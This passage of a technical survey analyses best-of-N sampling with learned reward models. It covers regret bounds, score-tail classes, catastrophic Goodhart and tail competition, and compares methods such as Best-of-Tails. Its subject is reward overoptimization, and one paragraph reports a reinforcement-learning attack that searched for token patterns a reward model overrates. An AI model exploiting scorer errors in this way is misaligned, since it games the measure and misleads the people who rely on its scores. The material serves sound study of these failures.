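The excess-density divergence is the mean excess from the earlier analysis of rejection sampling. Suppose π* returns one particular response with probability 0.1 and otherwise behaves like the reference model, which produces that response once in 10,000 draws. The average coverage is about 101, but the excess-density divergence is only 0.098 at M = 16. Failing to reproduce that response can therefore lower the win rate by at most slightly more than 0.1.

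The proof follows the same route as the one for expected reward, in five steps:

1. Cap the density ratios of π* at M and spread the removed probability over responses whose ratios are below M. This moves a probability of E_M, so the true win rate falls by at most E_M.
2. Evaluate the capped policy with r̂ instead of r*. By the inequality above, this changes its win rate by at most M·ε_pw.
3. Imitate the capped policy by rejection sampling from N candidates. The learned win rate falls by at most exp(−N/M), which bounds the chance that every attempt fails.
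4. Replace the imitation's choice with the best-of-N winner from the same batch, which can't lower the learned win rate.
5. Evaluate the winner with r* again. Because best-of-N has density ratios of at most N, this costs at most N·ε_pw.

Adding the costs gives

regret ≤ E_M(π*) + (M + N)·ε_pw + exp(−N/M).

With M = N/ln(1/ε_pw), the last term equals ε_pw. The regret is therefore at most of order N·ε_pw·ln(1/ε_pw) plus the excess-density divergence at the cap N/ln(1/ε_pw), which is how Sriraman and Block state the theorem. The proof gives a slightly stronger bound, because its error term is only N·ε_pw·(1 + 1/ln(1/ε_pw)) + ε_pw, so the logarithm is needed only in the cap.

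For a comparison policy with average coverage C, E_M is at most C/(4M), so choosing the best N gives regret of order √(C·ε_pw), up to a logarithmic factor.

### How large the bound is

At ε_pw = 0.01, the error terms alone exceed 1 from N = 82 onward, and N·ε_pw reaches 1 at N = 100. With all constants set to 1, the theorem as stated becomes uninformative at N = 22. Even a bound below 1 may not be useful, because a single draw from the reference model has a win rate of 0.5, so its regret is never above 0.5.

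If the learned scores have no ties, there is a simpler and often better bound. Best-of-N then has a learned win rate of exactly N/(N + 1), so its true win rate is at least

N/(N + 1) − N·ε_pw.

This lower bound on the true win rate is largest near N = 1/√ε_pw − 1, where it equals (1 − √ε_pw)². At ε_pw = 0.01, the bound is 0.81 for best-of-9 but only 0.34 for best-of-64. For N near the maximizer, regret against any comparison policy is below 2·√ε_pw, however poorly the reference model covers that policy, because no policy can have a win rate above 1.

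The true win rate can actually fall at large N. Suppose about 0.5 percent of responses are the worst under r* but score above all others under r̂, and r̂ orders every other pair correctly. Then ε_pw is 0.01. The true win rate of best-of-N peaks at 0.87 near N = 14, falls to 0.71 at N = 64, and is below 0.5 from N = 137 onward.

Sriraman and Block report no measured values of ε_pw. An evaluator can estimate it from how often a reward model agrees with human choices, but must account for labeling mistakes. Suppose the agreement is 80 percent and annotators pick the worse response 10 percent of the time. If the reward model's errors are independent of the annotators' errors, ε_pw is 0.125. It could be as low as 0.1 if they err on different pairs, or as high as 0.3 if the reward model errs on every pair the annotators mislabel. Label noise of this size is plausible for close pairs, on which Yagubyan's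 judges often contradicted their own majority verdicts.

The test pairs also have to come from the reference model. Pukdee and colleagues describe common datasets that pair the best of several candidates with the worst, or that compare responses from models of different capacities. Such pairs can be much easier to order. Suppose a reward model orders two responses at random when their true percentiles differ by less than 0.1, and correctly otherwise. It misorders 9.5 percent of independent pairs from the reference model, but fewer than one in a million pairs made of the best and worst of 8 candidates.

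With ε_pw = 0.125, the general bound cannot guarantee an improvement over a single draw at any N, because that requires ε_pw below 1/12. A direct calculation for N = 2 gives a stronger guarantee. Without ties, the true win rate of best-of-2 is 2/3 minus the average percentile gap over all pairs, with correctly ordered pairs counted as zero. Even if all errors fall on the widest gaps, the win rate stays above 0.5 as long as ε_pw is below 0.25, and it is at least 0.57 at ε_pw = 0.125. Improvement can therefore be guaranteed for a reward model with realistic accuracy, but only for a very small N. The general bound would need ε_pw below about 0.0001 to give any guarantee at the 8,192 candidates used by Huang and colleagues.

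When rewards are pass-or-fail, at least half of all pairs of responses have the same true reward. If the learned scores never tie, each of these pairs adds ½ to the error, so ε_pw is at least 0.25 even for a scorer that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. Sriraman and Block say that their theorem recovers the earlier result for pass-or-fail rewards, but with such a scorer the bound exceeds 1 for every N above 2.

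We can fix this problem by transforming the scores. The winner under r̂ also maximizes every non-decreasing function of r̂, so the proof still holds if we replace the pairwise error of r̂ with that of the transformed scores. If we set all scores below a cutoff to 0 and all others to 1, the pairwise error is at most the share of responses that the cutoff misclassifies. For the perfect ranker, this share is zero at the right cutoff.

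### What no selection rule can avoid

Sriraman and Block show that some regret is unavoidable by considering an arbitrary algorithm when every response has the same learned score. The algorithm's density ratio relative to the reference model has mean one, so by Markov's inequality it is at most 2 on at least half of the reference model's distribution. They choose a set of responses with total reference probability ε from that half, and give those responses true reward 1 and all others 0. The algorithm returns a rewarded response with probability at most 2ε. A comparison policy that makes these responses M times as likely as under the reference model returns one with probability M·ε, as long as M·ε is at most 1.

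Each unit of probability on the rewarded set adds ½ to the win rate, so the regret is at least (M − 2)·ε/2. For M ≥ 4, this is at least M·ε/4. M·ε is the minimum over all caps of the cap times ε plus the excess-density divergence. With ε = 0.01 and M = 50, the regret is at least 0.24. Best-of-N with the right N matches this lower bound up to a logarithmic factor.

The construction depends on ties. A constant scorer carries no information, yet its pairwise error is below 0.01 because r* also ties on almost every pair. If the learned scores had no ties, a pairwise error of 0.01 would limit the regret to 0.19.

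A regret of order √ε_pw is still unavoidable when scores have no ties. A policy with learned win rate 1 − η puts at least half of its probability on the top 2η of responses. Among these responses, some set with probability ε_pw/2 under the reference model receives at least ε_pw/(8η) of the policy's probability, and r* may rank that set last. The two losses, of order η and ε_pw/η, balance when η is of order √ε_pw, which gives a regret of the same order. Best-of-N achieves this order, so it is optimal up to a constant factor when there are no ties.

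The lower bound on sample count uses a perfect scorer and pass-or-fail rewards. If one response in M passes, N samples contain no pass with probability (1 − 1/M)^N. In that case the regret against a policy that always passes is ½, so an expected regret of at most δ requires about M·ln(1/(2δ)) samples. For M = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,300 samples. With a perfect scorer and no ties, best-of-N needs only about 1/δ samples, or 19 here, because a response near the 95th percentile wins about 95 percent of comparisons.

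### Choosing from the top fraction

Best-of-N needs an N large enough to find good responses but small enough to avoid flawed ones. Sriraman and Block separate these requirements with a rule that draws N candidates and returns one at random from the N/M with the highest learned scores, rounding N/M up. If M is at least N, this is ordinary best-of-N.

The rule comes from maximizing the expected learned score minus R times the excess-density divergence at cap M. Exceeding the cap never improves this objective, because moving a unit of probability above it raises the expected score by at most R, which the penalty offsets. The best policy therefore makes the highest-scoring responses M times as likely as under the reference model until the probabilities sum to 1. This is the reference model restricted to the top 1/M of its probability, ranked by learned score.

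The regret bound is of order

E_M(π*) + M·ε_pw + 1/N.

No response becomes more than M times as likely, however many candidates the developer draws, so the scorer's error enters as M·ε_pw instead of N·ε_pw. The 1/N term comes from estimating the top fraction from a finite batch. With k = ⌈N/M⌉ and no ties, the learned win rate is 1 − (k + 1)/(2(N + 1)), compared with 1 − 1/(2M) for the exact top fraction. For N = 64 and M = 10, these are 0.938 and 0.950.

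In the earlier example with 0.5 percent of flawed responses, the true win rates are:

| N | Best-of-N | Random choice from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| 64 | 0.714 | 0.898 |
| 256 | 0.276 | 0.903 |
| 1,024 | 0.010 | 0.904 |

The guarantee does not worsen as N grows, but the win rate can fall because of rounding. With M = 10, going from 10 to 11 candidates raises k from 1 to 2 and lowers the learned win rate from 0.909 to 0.875.

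The published theorem allows ties, but its 1/N term is too small when they occur. Suppose the scorer is perfect, exactly 10 percent of responses pass, and a developer uses M = 10 with N = 1,000. The rule picks from the top 100, but about half of all batches contain fewer than 100 passes. As a result, the rule returns a failing response 3.8 percent of the time, which lowers the win rate by 0.019, whereas the 1/N term is only 0.001. This loss shrinks as √(M/N), which is slower than 1/N.

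The cap M still needs tuning, and finding the best value, which minimizes M·ε_pw + E_M(π*), requires knowing both the scorer's error and the reference model's coverage. For scores without ties and a large N, the true win rate is at least about 1 − 1/(2M) − M·ε_pw, so M = 1/√(2·ε_pw) is a reasonable choice. At ε_pw = 0.01, M is about 7, which guarantees a true win rate of about 0.86, compared with 0.81 for best-of-N at its best N. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain more common where developers do not need a guarantee that holds as N grows.

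### Opponents other than the reference model

Many evaluations compare responses with those of a stronger model. Sriraman and Block extend their bounds to any opponent that makes no response more than L times as likely as the reference model does. Without ties, the true win rate of best-of-N against such an opponent is at least 1 − L/(N + 1) − L·N·ε_pw, which multiplies the scorer's error term by L. With ε_pw = 0.01 and N = 9, the bound is 0.62 for L = 2 and 0.43 for L = 3.

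L is probably enormous for a stronger model, because such a model writes long responses that the reference model would almost never produce. The problem is worse for Hosseini and colleagues, because their duality gap allows every possible opponent, so L becomes the largest density ratio of any policy.

The bound for the top-fraction rule also replaces 1/N with √(M/N). The probability of winning against the reference model rises linearly with a response's percentile, so errors in the estimated cutoff largely cancel. But the probability of winning against another opponent may rise steeply just above the cutoff. Sriraman and Block leave open whether the slower √(M/N) rate is necessary.

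The paper already assumes that the opponent's percentile has density at most L, which allows a better rate when there are no ties. The chance of beating the opponent then rises with slope at most L, so an error in the cutoff causes a loss of at most L/2 times the error's size. The extra term is therefore of order L/√(MN). For M = 10, N = 1,000 and L = 3, it is at most 0.016 instead of 0.1.

### Is best-of-N optimal?

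The two analyses reach different conclusions because they differ in both the objective and the measure of error:

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Expected true reward | True win rate |
| Scorer's error | Squared reward error | Pairwise error |
| Error on a policy grows with | Root mean square of its density ratio | Its largest density ratio |
| Best-of-N at its best N | Order ε_RM^(2/3), while order ε_RM is possible | Within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound |
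| Rule whose guarantee does not worsen with N | InferenceTimePessimism | Random choice from the top fraction |

The third row explains most of the disagreement. With squared error, a policy can have a few very large density ratios with little penalty, as long as their mean square stays small. Best-of-N can approximate such a policy only by raising N, which increases the density ratios of all top-scoring responses, while the chi-squared rule raises only a few of them. With pairwise error, the largest ratio determines the penalty, so capping the ratios makes sense, and best-of-N already caps them at N.

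Huang and colleagues choose squared error because it is the most common measure in the theory and because developers can minimize it by fitting rewards or preferences. They acknowledge that it may not be the tightest measure, so their bounds may be conservative. Sriraman and Block prefer win rate because they have doubts about a numerical true reward and because developers usually evaluate chat models by comparisons.

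The choice between win rate and expected reward matters when a few responses are far better than the rest. Suppose the scorer places the right tenth of responses at the top but orders them at random. The better half of that tenth has rewards near 1, and all other responses have rewards near 0. The pairwise error is only 0.005. At large N, best-of-N has a true win rate of 0.95, compared with 0.975 for a policy that always returns one of the best 5 percent. But its expected reward is 0.5, while that policy's is close to 1. If the reward measures how much money a plan earns or how serious a remaining bug is, the win rate reflects little of this loss. When rewards have no upper limit, Sriraman and Block prove that the expected-reward regret can be arbitrarily large even if ε_pw and the excess-density divergence are both tiny.

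Jain and colleagues also warn that a high win rate does not imply low regret. They compute the win rate with r̂, so the warning does not apply to the true win rate, which already counts the scorer's mistakes.

The chi-squared rule can do badly on win rate. In one case of a construction by Sriraman and Block, 90 percent of responses are mediocre and score 0, 9.9 percent are the best and score 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 percent are the worst and score 1. The pairwise error is 0.002. The win-rate regret against a policy that always returns one of the best responses is 0.0095 for choosing from the exact top tenth, 0.045 for best-of-N at its best N, and at least 0.087 for the chi-squared rule at every penalty β. The chi-squared rule does worst because the large score gap makes it favor the worst responses.

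This does not contradict Huang and colleagues' guarantee. If the true rewards for the three types are 0.5, 1 and 0, the squared reward error is 0.017 even after shifting the scores by the constant that minimizes it, and their bound allows an expected-reward regret of up to 0.82. If a developer replaces the scores with percentiles, counting ties as half, the chi-squared rule's win-rate regret falls to about 0.010. The raw score gaps therefore cause the rule's failure in this example, not the chi-squared penalty.

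## Heavy and light tails of reward-model scores

The bounds on true quality in the previous two sections depend on a scorer's average squared or pairwise error. As N grows, best-of-N returns responses from an ever smaller region at the top of the score distribution, where average error constrains quality only weakly.

### Tail classes

A score X has a heavy upper tail if P(X > t) falls more slowly than every exponential, so that e^(λt)·P(X > t) grows without limit for every λ > 0. A tail that falls at least as fast as some exponential is light. Gaussian and Laplace tails are light, while lognormal and Student's t tails are heavy.

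The sub-Weibull classes cover part of both groups. A score is sub-Weibull with parameter θ and scale K if E[exp((|X|/K)^θ)] ≤ 2, which implies

P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ).

θ = 2 gives the sub-Gaussian scores of earlier sections, θ = 1 gives exponential decay, and θ below 1 allows heavy tails. At t = 5K the limit is 3 in 10¹¹ for θ = 2, 0.013 for θ = 1 and 0.21 for θ = 0.5. Lognormal and Student's t tails are too heavy for any θ.

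The learned score r̂, the true reward r* and the error r̂ − r* can have different tails. If r* is pass or fail, it has no tail, so the error is exactly as heavy-tailed as the score. If r* is a trading profit, a heavy tail in r̂ may accurately reflect r*. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the error can be heavy-tailed even when the score is light-tailed, because a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true reward could cancel, though they consider this unlikely. A model with a limited response length can write only finitely many responses, so its scores are bounded. Calling them "heavy-tailed" means that a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over the range they reach.

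### Bounded scores with bad winners

An increasing transformation can change the tail class without changing the winner. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* raises the absolute value of each score to a power and keeps its sign. The eighth power turns a sub-Gaussian score into a sub-Weibull one with θ = 1/4. Conversely, the logistic function maps any score into the interval from 0 to 1, where Hoeffding's inequality gives the familiar deviation bound of 0.170 for the average at N = 64. Boundedness therefore guarantees a stable average but is not evidence of the winner's quality.

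That quality depends on how true reward varies with rank. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write Q(u) for the expected true reward of a response at percentile u of the learned score. Since the winner's percentile has density N·u^(N−1), the expected true reward of best-of-N is

V(N) = ∫ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du.

At N = 64, 47 percent of winners come from the top 1 percent of scores. If two scorers have the same Q except in the top share δ of scores, their values of V(N) differ by at most the range of the true reward times a factor of 1 − (1 − δ)^N. In the earlier example with one flawed response in 10,000, this factor is 0.006 at N = 64 and 0.56 at N = 8,192.

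Gui and colleagues also prove that V(N) has no more turning points than Q. If true quality falls as N grows, Q must fall somewhere too.

### How fast the winning score can grow

The sub-Gaussian limit on the expected maximum used exponential moments, which may be infinite when θ is below 1. The function ψ(x) = exp(x^θ) − 1 can replace the exponential, but it is convex only above x₀ = ((1 − θ)/θ)^(1/θ). Write M for the largest |X_i|/K. Applying Jensen's inequality to max(M, x₀) gives

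ψ(E[max(M, x₀)]) ≤ ψ(x₀) + Σ E[ψ(|X_i|/K)] ≤ ψ(x₀) + N,

and solving for the expected maximum gives

E[max |X_i|] ≤ K·(ln(N + e^((1−θ)/θ)))^(1/θ).

The limit grows like (ln N)^(1/θ), and independent Weibull scores reach this rate. For θ = 1/2, the limit rises from 17.6K at N = 64 to 69K at N = 4,096, while the sub-Gaussian limit rises by a factor of only 1.4.

The theorem for best-of-N in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* reaches the same rate through the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large density ratios more heavily than the Kullback–Leibler divergence does. At order 2 it is the logarithm of the mean squared density ratio, at most ln(N²/(2N − 1)) for best-of-N, or 3.47 at N = 64. If D is this divergence, the expected learned score rises by at most

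K·(2^(1/θ)·(D + c)^(1/θ) + 2),

where c depends on θ and on the order of the divergence. The theorem has a structural assumption. Among responses with a given score, best-of-N must pick each with the same relative probability as the reference model. This holds if the rule breaks ties at random, but not if it prefers the shorter of two tied responses.

The direct inequality is tighter for best-of-N. With scores centered at zero, θ = 1/2 and N = 64, the theorem's bound at order 2 is at least 93K. However, the theorem covers any policy with a small Rényi divergence, including policies produced by reinforcement learning.

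If we assume only that the scores have finite variance σ², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain to σ(N − 1)/√(2N − 1), which is 5.6σ at N = 64 and grows like √N. All these limits apply to the learned score, and a slow rise in that score does not mean that true quality rises with it.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues prove that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model does not protect true quality when the learned score is heavy-tailed. For any such score, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected score and arbitrarily small divergence.

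The construction raises the probability of responses scoring above t to c/t. Those responses add at least c to the expected score, while the divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/P(X > t)). Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. For example, suppose P(X > t) = t⁻³ for t above 1. With c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the expected score rises by more than 10 at a divergence of 0.0003. For a sub-Gaussian score with s = 1, the same divergence allows a gain of at most 0.024.

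If the true reward is light-tailed, its mean barely changes under this policy, because a small divergence can only slightly shift the mean of a light-tailed distribution. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Best-of-N cannot produce the policy in this example. That policy makes some responses 10¹³ times as likely as the reference model does, but best-of-64 can make them at most 64 times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* therefore concludes that best-of-N avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart under sub-Weibull scores.

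The selected response's expected true quality can still fall back to that of a single draw. Kwa and colleagues model the learned score as true reward plus an independent error, and condition on the sum exceeding a threshold. If the error has a regular heavy tail and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected true reward approaches its unconditional mean as the threshold rises, because a very high score almost always comes from an extreme error. The expected true reward under best-of-N approaches the same mean as N grows, because the output distribution is a weighted average over top fractions of the reference model's responses. The result covers Weibull errors with θ = 1/2, so the learned score can satisfy the (ln N)² bound while the gain in true reward disappears.

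If instead the error's tail falls faster than every exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the expected true reward grows without bound. This result requires the error to be independent of the true reward, a condition Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate. They give an example in which the true reward is standard Gaussian and the error is Gaussian with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed at every level of true reward, but the highest scores all come from true rewards between −1 and 1, so the expected true reward approaches a finite limit. They state that this limit is 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, because within that range a higher true reward still makes an extreme score more likely.

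Their synthetic experiment tests best-of-N with N from 1 to 65,536 and 100 trials at each setting. The true reward is Gaussian or Student's t with 10 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 2. The error has a standard deviation of 1, except when it follows a Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance.

| Error | True reward of the winner as N grows |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | Rises throughout |
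| Lognormal, or Student's t with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom | In 5 of 6 cases, rises and then declines from about N = 100 to 1,000 |
| Lévy | Never clearly above zero |

In the sixth case, the peak comes near the end of the tested range, so the experiment can hardly confirm a later decline. With 100 trials, the standard error of each average can be around 0.2, so the exact positions of the peaks are also uncertain. None of the heavy-tailed errors in the table is sub-Weibull, so the (ln N)^(1/θ) bound does not apply to them.

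### When the true reward is bounded

For a bounded true reward, Gui and colleagues find three possible limits under independent errors. The limits are easiest to see when the true reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a response with score s is correct are the prior odds times f(s − 1)/f(s), where f is the density of the error. If 30 percent of responses are correct, the prior odds are 3 to 7.

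- With Gaussian errors the ratio grows without limit, so the highest scores almost always belong to correct responses.
- With Laplace errors of scale 1 the ratio levels off at e, and the probability of a correct winner approaches 0.54.
- With Student's t errors the ratio returns to 1, and the probability returns to 0.30.

The simulations used 20,000 candidate sets per setting and N up to 512. Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom produced a decline in accuracy at every tested correlation between score and true reward. With 30 degrees of freedom, accuracy was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the mean. At practical values of N, a light tail can therefore look the same as a heavy tail whose effect appears only at larger N.

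Best-of-N selection can fail even with Gaussian errors if their spread depends on response quality. When bad responses have the most variable scores, the true reward of the selected response approaches that of those bad responses as N grows, which can be far below that of a random draw. In one simulation where selection failed this way, the scorer still ordered up to 83 percent of pairs correctly.

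### Correct and incorrect answers compete

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* studies this failure for problems with checkable answers. Suppose the scores of correct answers are Gaussian with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers are Gaussian with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. Going from one candidate to two improves accuracy exactly when μ_c > μ_w. As N grows, the probability that the selected answer comes from the group with the larger standard deviation approaches 1. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation.

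The highest of N Gaussian scores lies roughly σ·√(2·ln N) above the mean. Setting the two maxima equal gives

μ_c + σ_c·√(2·ln N) = μ_w + σ_w·√(2·ln N), and so N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

For a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.3, the top score among wrong answers reaches the top score among correct ones near N = 260. This crossover is very sensitive to the spread gap, falling from about N = 2,980 at a spread gap of 0.25 to about N = 59 at 0.35.

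The paper describes this number as a rough crossover point, not the exact best N, and the two can differ greatly. For example, when σ_c = 1, σ_w = 1.3, the mean gap is 1 and the pass rate is one half, numerical integration puts the highest accuracy, about 0.71, near N = 16. Accuracy is still about 0.64 at N = 260, and it falls below the 0.5 of a single draw only between N = 3,000 and 4,000. The formula overstates the maxima. With 130 answers in each group, the highest score is about 2.6 standard deviations above its group's mean, but the formula uses 3.3. The formula agreed well with the observed optimum in the paper's simulations, but this example shows that the agreement depends on the parameters.

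The model also explains why gains can be slow even when selection works. With a perfect selector, the failure rate falls exponentially in N. When selection relies on reward-model scores and correct answers have the larger score spread, the failure rate falls roughly as N^(1 − (σ_c/σ_w)²), apart from factors that change more slowly. For σ_c/σ_w = 1.2, the exponent is only −0.44.

To test the model on real scores, the researchers used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generating model. The problems came from MATH, GSM8K, MiniF2F and CodeContests. Correct answers had higher mean scores, and wrong answers often had larger variance, with one Skywork model as the main exception. Goodness-of-fit tests on one combination, MATH with Pythia-12B, found that standard distributions from extreme-value theory described the scores reasonably well. This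 supports the general picture but not the Gaussian formula, which also needs an accurate spread gap.

A stopping rule built on the formula needs no answer labels. It fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores on a prompt and treats the component with the higher mean as the correct answers. After at least 32 candidates, it stops sampling if the other component is wider and the estimated crossover has passed. The rule can mislabel the components, since wrong answers had the higher mean in 11 percent of the problem instances. With RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model for which accuracy often declined as more samples were drawn, the rule improved accuracy and used fewer samples on the datasets where accuracy declined. It did not improve accuracy where more samples kept helping, and a developer would not know in advance which kind of dataset they had.

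### Best-of-Tails

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adapt the selection rule to each prompt. They scale scores to the interval from 0 to 1 and model the distance U = 1 − r̂ from the maximum by

P(U ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ).

They call the tail heavy when κ is large, meaning that many responses score close to the maximum. At κ = 10, 79 percent of responses lie within 0.1 of the maximum, and at κ = 0.1 only one in 10¹⁰ does. This is nearly the opposite of the usual meaning, in which a heavy tail produces a few isolated extreme scores. The label also depends on the scale, since replacing U by U² keeps the ranking but doubles κ.

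The Hill estimator computes κ from the K highest scores. With scores sorted from highest to lowest,

κ̂ = (1/K)·Σ_{i≤K} ln((1 − r_(K+1))/(1 − r_(i))).

Hsu and colleagues use K = √N. They then set α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀), where κ₀ is typically the median estimate over prompts, and choose a candidate with probability proportional to

(1 + (α − 1)·r̂/λ)^(1/(α−1)).

As α approaches 1, these weights become the exponential weights of Soft Best-of-n. At α = 2, they are linear in the score. The rule is therefore more conservative on prompts where many responses score near the maximum.

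Hsu and colleagues equate Best-of-Tails at α = 2 with InferenceTimePessimism, but their formula leaves out the threshold that gives low-scoring responses zero weight. In the earlier example with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, InferenceTimePessimism picked the top response with probability 0.875 at β = 0.1. Best-of-Tails with λ = 0.1 and α = 2 gives the responses weights of 3, 6, 7 and 10, so it picks the top one with probability 0.38. Hsu and colleagues' formula for the pessimistic baseline also lacks a threshold, so the baseline's early plateau in their experiments may be weak evidence about Huang and colleagues' algorithm.

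The experiments covered GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with three reference models, four reward models and N up to 1,024. In the plots, Best-of-Tails reaches a higher peak accuracy than the pessimistic baseline and avoids the decline of best-of-N at large N. The pattern was similar on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended prompts, but the "true" reward came from another learned model. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the main results are presented as curves rather than a table of gains.

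### How reliable a tail estimate is

If the model for U is exactly right, the K logarithms in the Hill estimator behave like independent exponential variables with mean κ, and the relative standard error is 1/√K. At N = 64, the estimator uses only eight scores, so this error is 35 percent, and the estimate lies between 0.43κ and 1.80κ with probability 0.95. For a prompt with κ = κ₀, the estimated α ranges from 1.30 to 1.64 over this interval, while the intended value is 1.5. At N = 1,024, the relative standard error is still 18 percent. Hsu and colleagues warn that estimates have high variance below N = 50 and can be misleading when the scores have several peaks.

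Assuming the wrong maximum biases the estimate of κ, and more samples do not remove the bias. Suppose the scores on a prompt are uniform between 0 and 0.6. κ is 1 when measured from the true maximum of 0.6. If the developer assumes a maximum of 1, the estimate at N = 64 is typically about 0.09, so the rule treats the prompt as light-tailed.

Even a perfect estimate of κ would not show whether the highest-scoring responses are good. In the Gaussian competition model with a pass rate of one half, swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" leaves the distribution of scores unchanged but reverses which group wins at large N. Distinguishing the two cases requires labels or an assumption that replaces them.

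### Tail calibration

Gui and colleagues use labels to compute a signal, which is the average true reward of the top-ranked responses minus the average over all responses. The signal depends on the scores only through their ranks, so increasing transformations of the scores don't change it. If the signal is negative on one half of the prompts, they choose a cap on N from that half and test the cap on the other half.

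The method was applied to 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. Failures in the tail were rare and occurred only in code generation. The signal reliably predicted where a cap would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted it about as well. The cap was competitive with a soft version of best-of-N.

A controlled experiment tested what the signal can detect, using 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems. When the reward models saw both question and answer, there was no statistically significant decline in accuracy. When a Tulu reward model saw only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points by N = 256. The excess among the top 1 percent changed from +0.054 to −0.031.

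A positive signal is weaker evidence. In the Gaussian example above, the top eighth of responses, equivalent to the top four out of 32, has an accuracy of about 0.72, compared with 0.50 overall. The signal is clearly positive, yet accuracy falls below 0.5 at N = 4,000. More prompts would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal this decline, because 32 responses per prompt contain no direct information about the best of 4,000. Gui and colleagues likewise advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

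### What real reward models look like

Most direct measurements of scores show light tails on ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B-chat with the Starling 7B-alpha reward model and found that the scores were approximately Gaussian. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, scores from a smaller Pythia-based reward model also looked Gaussian, while the result for Starling was ambiguous.

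They also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama assigned it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that returned it 1 percent of the time would gain only about 0.02 in expected score at a divergence of 13.4. Best-of-N would almost never sample such a sequence. The search did not cover the whole space, so more extreme sequences may exist.

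Training can reach responses that sampling from the reference model does not. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* reports an attack that used reinforcement learning to search for token patterns that the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B overrates. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty, the upper tail of the scores grew heavier, and the rating by a separate reward model rose and then fell. A Rényi penalty reduced both effects. The tail therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy that writes the responses, so it has to be measured again when the policy changes.

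Light tails on ordinary text have not prevented overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to dependence between the error and the true reward, and the larger spread of wrong answers in the tail-competition data is one form of such dependence. Declines appear frequent in that data, while Gui and colleagues found few, but the two studies used different reward models and very different pool sizes. A decline that starts at several hundred candidates can appear in a pool of 10,000 responses per problem but not in a pool of 32.
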